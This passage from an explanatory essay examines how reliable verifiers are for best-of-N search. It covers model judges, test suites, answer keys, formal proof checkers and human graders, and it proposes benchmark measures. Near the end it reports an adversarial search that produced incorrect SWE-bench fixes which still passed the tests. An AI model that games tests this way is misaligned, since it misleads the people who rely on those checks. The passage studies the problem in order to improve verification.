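An audit is only as good as the check that decides which solutions are flawed. If the check rejects a share *d* of flawed solutions and a share *w* of sound ones, and the true flawed share is *r*, the auditor will observe

observed share = *dr* + *w*(1 − *r*), so *r* = (observed share − *w*) / (*d* − *w*)

Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong MATH-500 answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If it checked a search's selected answers and 8% were wrong, it would reject 20.2% of all the selected answers, and most of those it rejected would be correct. Correcting for the verifier's error rates recovers the 8%, but only if those rates are accurate. If the verifier really rejected 14.2% of correct answers, the same 20.2% rejection rate would imply that 11.5% of the selected answers were wrong.

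These error rates must come from selected solutions, because when one verifier accepts a flawed solution, another may well accept it too. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of verifiers in robotics, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) describe a verifier whose accuracy differed by eight points between computer-generated and real recordings of the same tasks. They recommend giving accepted cases to a panel of judges that the optimisation never used, and reporting the share that the panel rejects. But adding judges to the panel may help little. Gupta and Joshi report one estimate that nine frontier models provided only about two independent votes.

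A cheaper design is to have a model judge check every solution and have people read a random subset, including solutions the judge approved. The audit by Rao and colleagues suggests this could work. Their weaker model judge missed most of the flawed solutions, but multiplying its figures for the three groups by 3.9 gives 26%, 37% and 49%, close to the mathematicians' 28%, 35% and 49%. Calculating the factor from the same data guarantees a close fit on average, but a single factor could still have fit the individual groups poorly. A new search would need its own factor.

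For programs, the reference is usually a larger set of tests, and those miss errors as well. In one problem described by Ma and colleagues, a program must repeatedly remove two neighbouring numbers from a list, scoring the difference between them each time, and find the highest possible total. For the list 98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96, two programs that had passed all the benchmark's tests returned 159 and 167. The correct answer is 159, reached by removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, then 2 and 79 (21 + 61 + 77). The program that returned 167 had ignored the rule that the numbers must be neighbours when they are removed. Ma and colleagues found this case with a model trained to search for inputs on which two programs disagree. This method doesn't require a known answer, but a disagreement alone doesn't show which program is wrong.

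A stricter test suite can also reject good programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong. Answer keys also accept flawed solutions that reach the right answer, and they reject some correct responses. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, most often written in a different format, notation or language.

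Formal proof checkers, such as Lean's, avoid most of these problems once a proof is formalized. But they only establish that the proof is valid for the formal statement, which may not express the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that automatically translated answers into formal statements before proving them, and about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

People are still the usual reference for written proofs, but ProcessBench's experts often disagreed, and human graders missed errors in some of the proofs that Huang and colleagues re-examined. Wan and colleagues note that researchers seldom report the error rate of their human reference. Having two people read each solution independently gives a rough estimate of how many flawed solutions they miss. Suppose one reader marks 20 solutions as flawed, another marks 18, and 12 are on both lists. The second reader caught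 12 of the first reader's 20, or 60%. If the second reader also caught 60% of all the flawed solutions, there are 30, of which the two readers together found 26. The true total is probably higher because subtle errors tend to escape both readers.

### What a benchmark could add

The cheapest addition to ProcessBench would be the missing false-positive rates discussed earlier, for all flawed solutions and for those with right answers.

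A more useful figure for best-of-N would be precision at the top scores, calculated within each problem. Iyengar shows that when a verifier gives tied scores, best-of-N accuracy approaches the share of correct solutions among those with the highest score as N grows. If a judge gives the top score to 30 of 100 solutions to a problem, and 18 of those 30 are correct, a larger search will approach 60% accuracy, however well the judge ranks the other 70. A single precision figure for all problems combined would be misleading, because most of the top scores might go to easy problems.

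To measure precision among the solutions a verifier scores highest, a benchmark needs many solutions to each problem. Its creators can publish a large pool of solutions and have people label the ones each verifier selects. This is fairer than including cases that one verifier scored highly, as OpenAI did when it collected PRM800K, because those cases would penalise that verifier.

At Hard2Verify's rate of about two and a half hours per response, labelling 128 solutions to each of 200 problems would take about 65,000 hours. Labelling only the top choice of each of 20 verifiers for each problem would mean reading at most 4,000 solutions, which would take about 10,000 hours. It would take less time if the verifiers often agreed or if an answer key had already removed solutions with wrong answers. The organisers would have to add labels whenever a new verifier chose a solution that had not been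 labelled.

Some existing datasets nearly allow this measurement. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Weaver. The accompanying data include 100 solutions to each problem in MATH-500 and to each of 646 GPQA questions, with verdicts from eight language-model judges and scores from 19 reward models. Anyone can therefore compare the solutions these verifiers would select at many values of N, although the labels cover only the answers, not the reasoning.

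*MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark with step labels for medical reasoning, also tests its own PRM on selecting among 64 solutions to exam questions. The paper concludes that the PRM is unreliable when used alone to pick a solution, though its scores sometimes slightly improve a majority vote. This test also measures the accuracy of final answers, so people would still have to read the selected solutions to find out how many are well reasoned.

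Wan and colleagues propose a harsher test that deliberately searches for cases a verifier wrongly accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe such a search on SWE-bench Verified. The attacker found an incorrect fix that passed the tests on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt, and on 28.5% when it could revise its attempts. These figures don't predict an ordinary generator's false discovery rate, because an ordinary generator isn't set up to deceive the tests.
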